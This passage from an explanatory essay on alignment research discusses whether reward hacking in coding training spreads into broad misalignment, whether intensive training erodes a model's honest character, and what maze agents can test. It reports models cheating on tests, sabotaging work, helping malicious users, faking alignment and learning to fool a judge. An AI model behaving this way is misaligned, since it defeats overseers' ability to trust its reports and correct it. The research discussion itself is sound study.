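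This last result is hard to explain with the persona selection model. A character who cheats after being told that cheating is a serious wrong sounds worse than one who writes careless code, so the misbehavior should have spread. It may not have spread because the models had learned to ignore the instruction, since they never mentioned it in their reasoning. A lack of suitable characters doesn't explain the result, because both models became broadly misaligned when the researchers fine-tuned them on written examples of bad behavior.

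Earlier studies had found the opposite. In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on coding tasks from the company's real training. Once it learned to cheat, it also sabotaged work, cooperated with malicious users and pretended to be aligned. In most of their experiments, the model had first read synthetic documents describing the loopholes, but misalignment also appeared when a prompt mentioned them instead. When the UK's AI Security Institute repeated the experiment on open models, the models cheated reliably, but misalignment varied between runs and stayed low, at roughly 4% to 12% in the best cases.

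The 2026 team suggest several reasons for the difference. Their tasks required many different tricks, so the models may have learned a set of techniques, whereas a model with one or two tricks learns "I am a cheater". Reading about loopholes may also teach a model to see cheating as a single trait that goes with malice. Or their training may have been too weak, and Kimi in particular was hard to train. Other researchers commented that several private attempts to produce misalignment this way had also failed and gone unpublished, so the published results would make the effect look more common than it is.

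Wang and colleagues rewarded o3-mini for inaccurate answers, and their result still shows that reinforcement learning can make misbehavior spread. Someone who deliberately gives a stranger wrong health advice is easy to recognize as malicious, while someone who gets around a faulty test might just be practical. If that explains the difference, then whether misbehavior spreads depends on what the rewarded behavior suggests about whoever is doing it, as the persona account predicts. Rewarding both kinds of behavior in the same model, with the same amount of training, would test this directly.

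### Does heavy training wear the character away?

Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues think that training a model intensively on long, difficult tasks could distort the character it was given earlier. In their scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, a company first trains its model to be helpful and honest. The later training on tasks gradually distorts this character because it rewards getting results and looking honest more reliably than being honest.

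Byrnes argues that a model can be taught honesty by having it write about its own honesty because, in human text, people who promise to be honest usually are. This connection weakens as training moves the network further from that text. Developers could use a fixed judge to pull the model back, but a model trained hard against the judge may learn to fool it, while one trained gently may keep drifting.

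Others expect the character to survive. In the discussion of Byrnes's argument, one participant put the chance above 50% that early character training, with continued training to maintain it, would keep the model's good character in charge even as it learned to pursue long-term goals. The participant noted that people pursue difficult subgoals all the time and usually notice when these start to conflict with what they care about. The persona selection model also allows for this outcome, because a character can be ambitious and good at coding and still be the same character.

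Developers often compare pretraining and reinforcement learning by how much computing each uses, but that is a poor guide to which has more influence. A billion pass-or-fail grades would supply at most about 0.003% of the information that Ord estimates pretraining supplies. This suggests that most of what the network knows will continue to come from text. Training could still change the network's character while leaving its knowledge almost untouched, because picking a different character takes very little information.

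The cheating experiment doesn't fit either view neatly. The training changed how the models worked on coding tasks without visibly changing their character elsewhere, so it neither replaced their character nor selected a worse one. The experiment also used far less training than companies give their own models. By contrast, in OpenAI's test of documents about well-behaved AI, further reinforcement learning affected the model's conduct more than the documents did.

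### What small agents can show about large ones

Agents in mazes and grids are useful for testing claims about reward that don't depend on an understanding of people. For example, a designer who believes user feedback will correct a bad reward can train an agent on the wrong goal, correct the reward, and check whether the old preference returns in new levels. Researchers can repeat this test with hundreds of random seeds, which would be too expensive with a system that costs millions of dollars to train. The proposed experiment on linked traits is also small enough to run this way. If habits became linked in an agent that had never seen text, a system like Ineffable's could develop something like a character from its own experience, and its designers would have some influence over which traits went together.

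The agents can't show how a system behaves once it understands that people are judging it. Byrnes's worry about agents trying not to get caught applies only to an agent that can model its overseers, which the maze agent can't do. The agents also can't show what happens when a system trained on its own experience starts dealing with people. The self-trained Diplomacy agent's trouble with outsiders is only a hint, since misjudging a rival in a board game is much less serious than misunderstanding what people value. An agent trained without human data would have to learn what people want while its rewards were already shaping its behavior.
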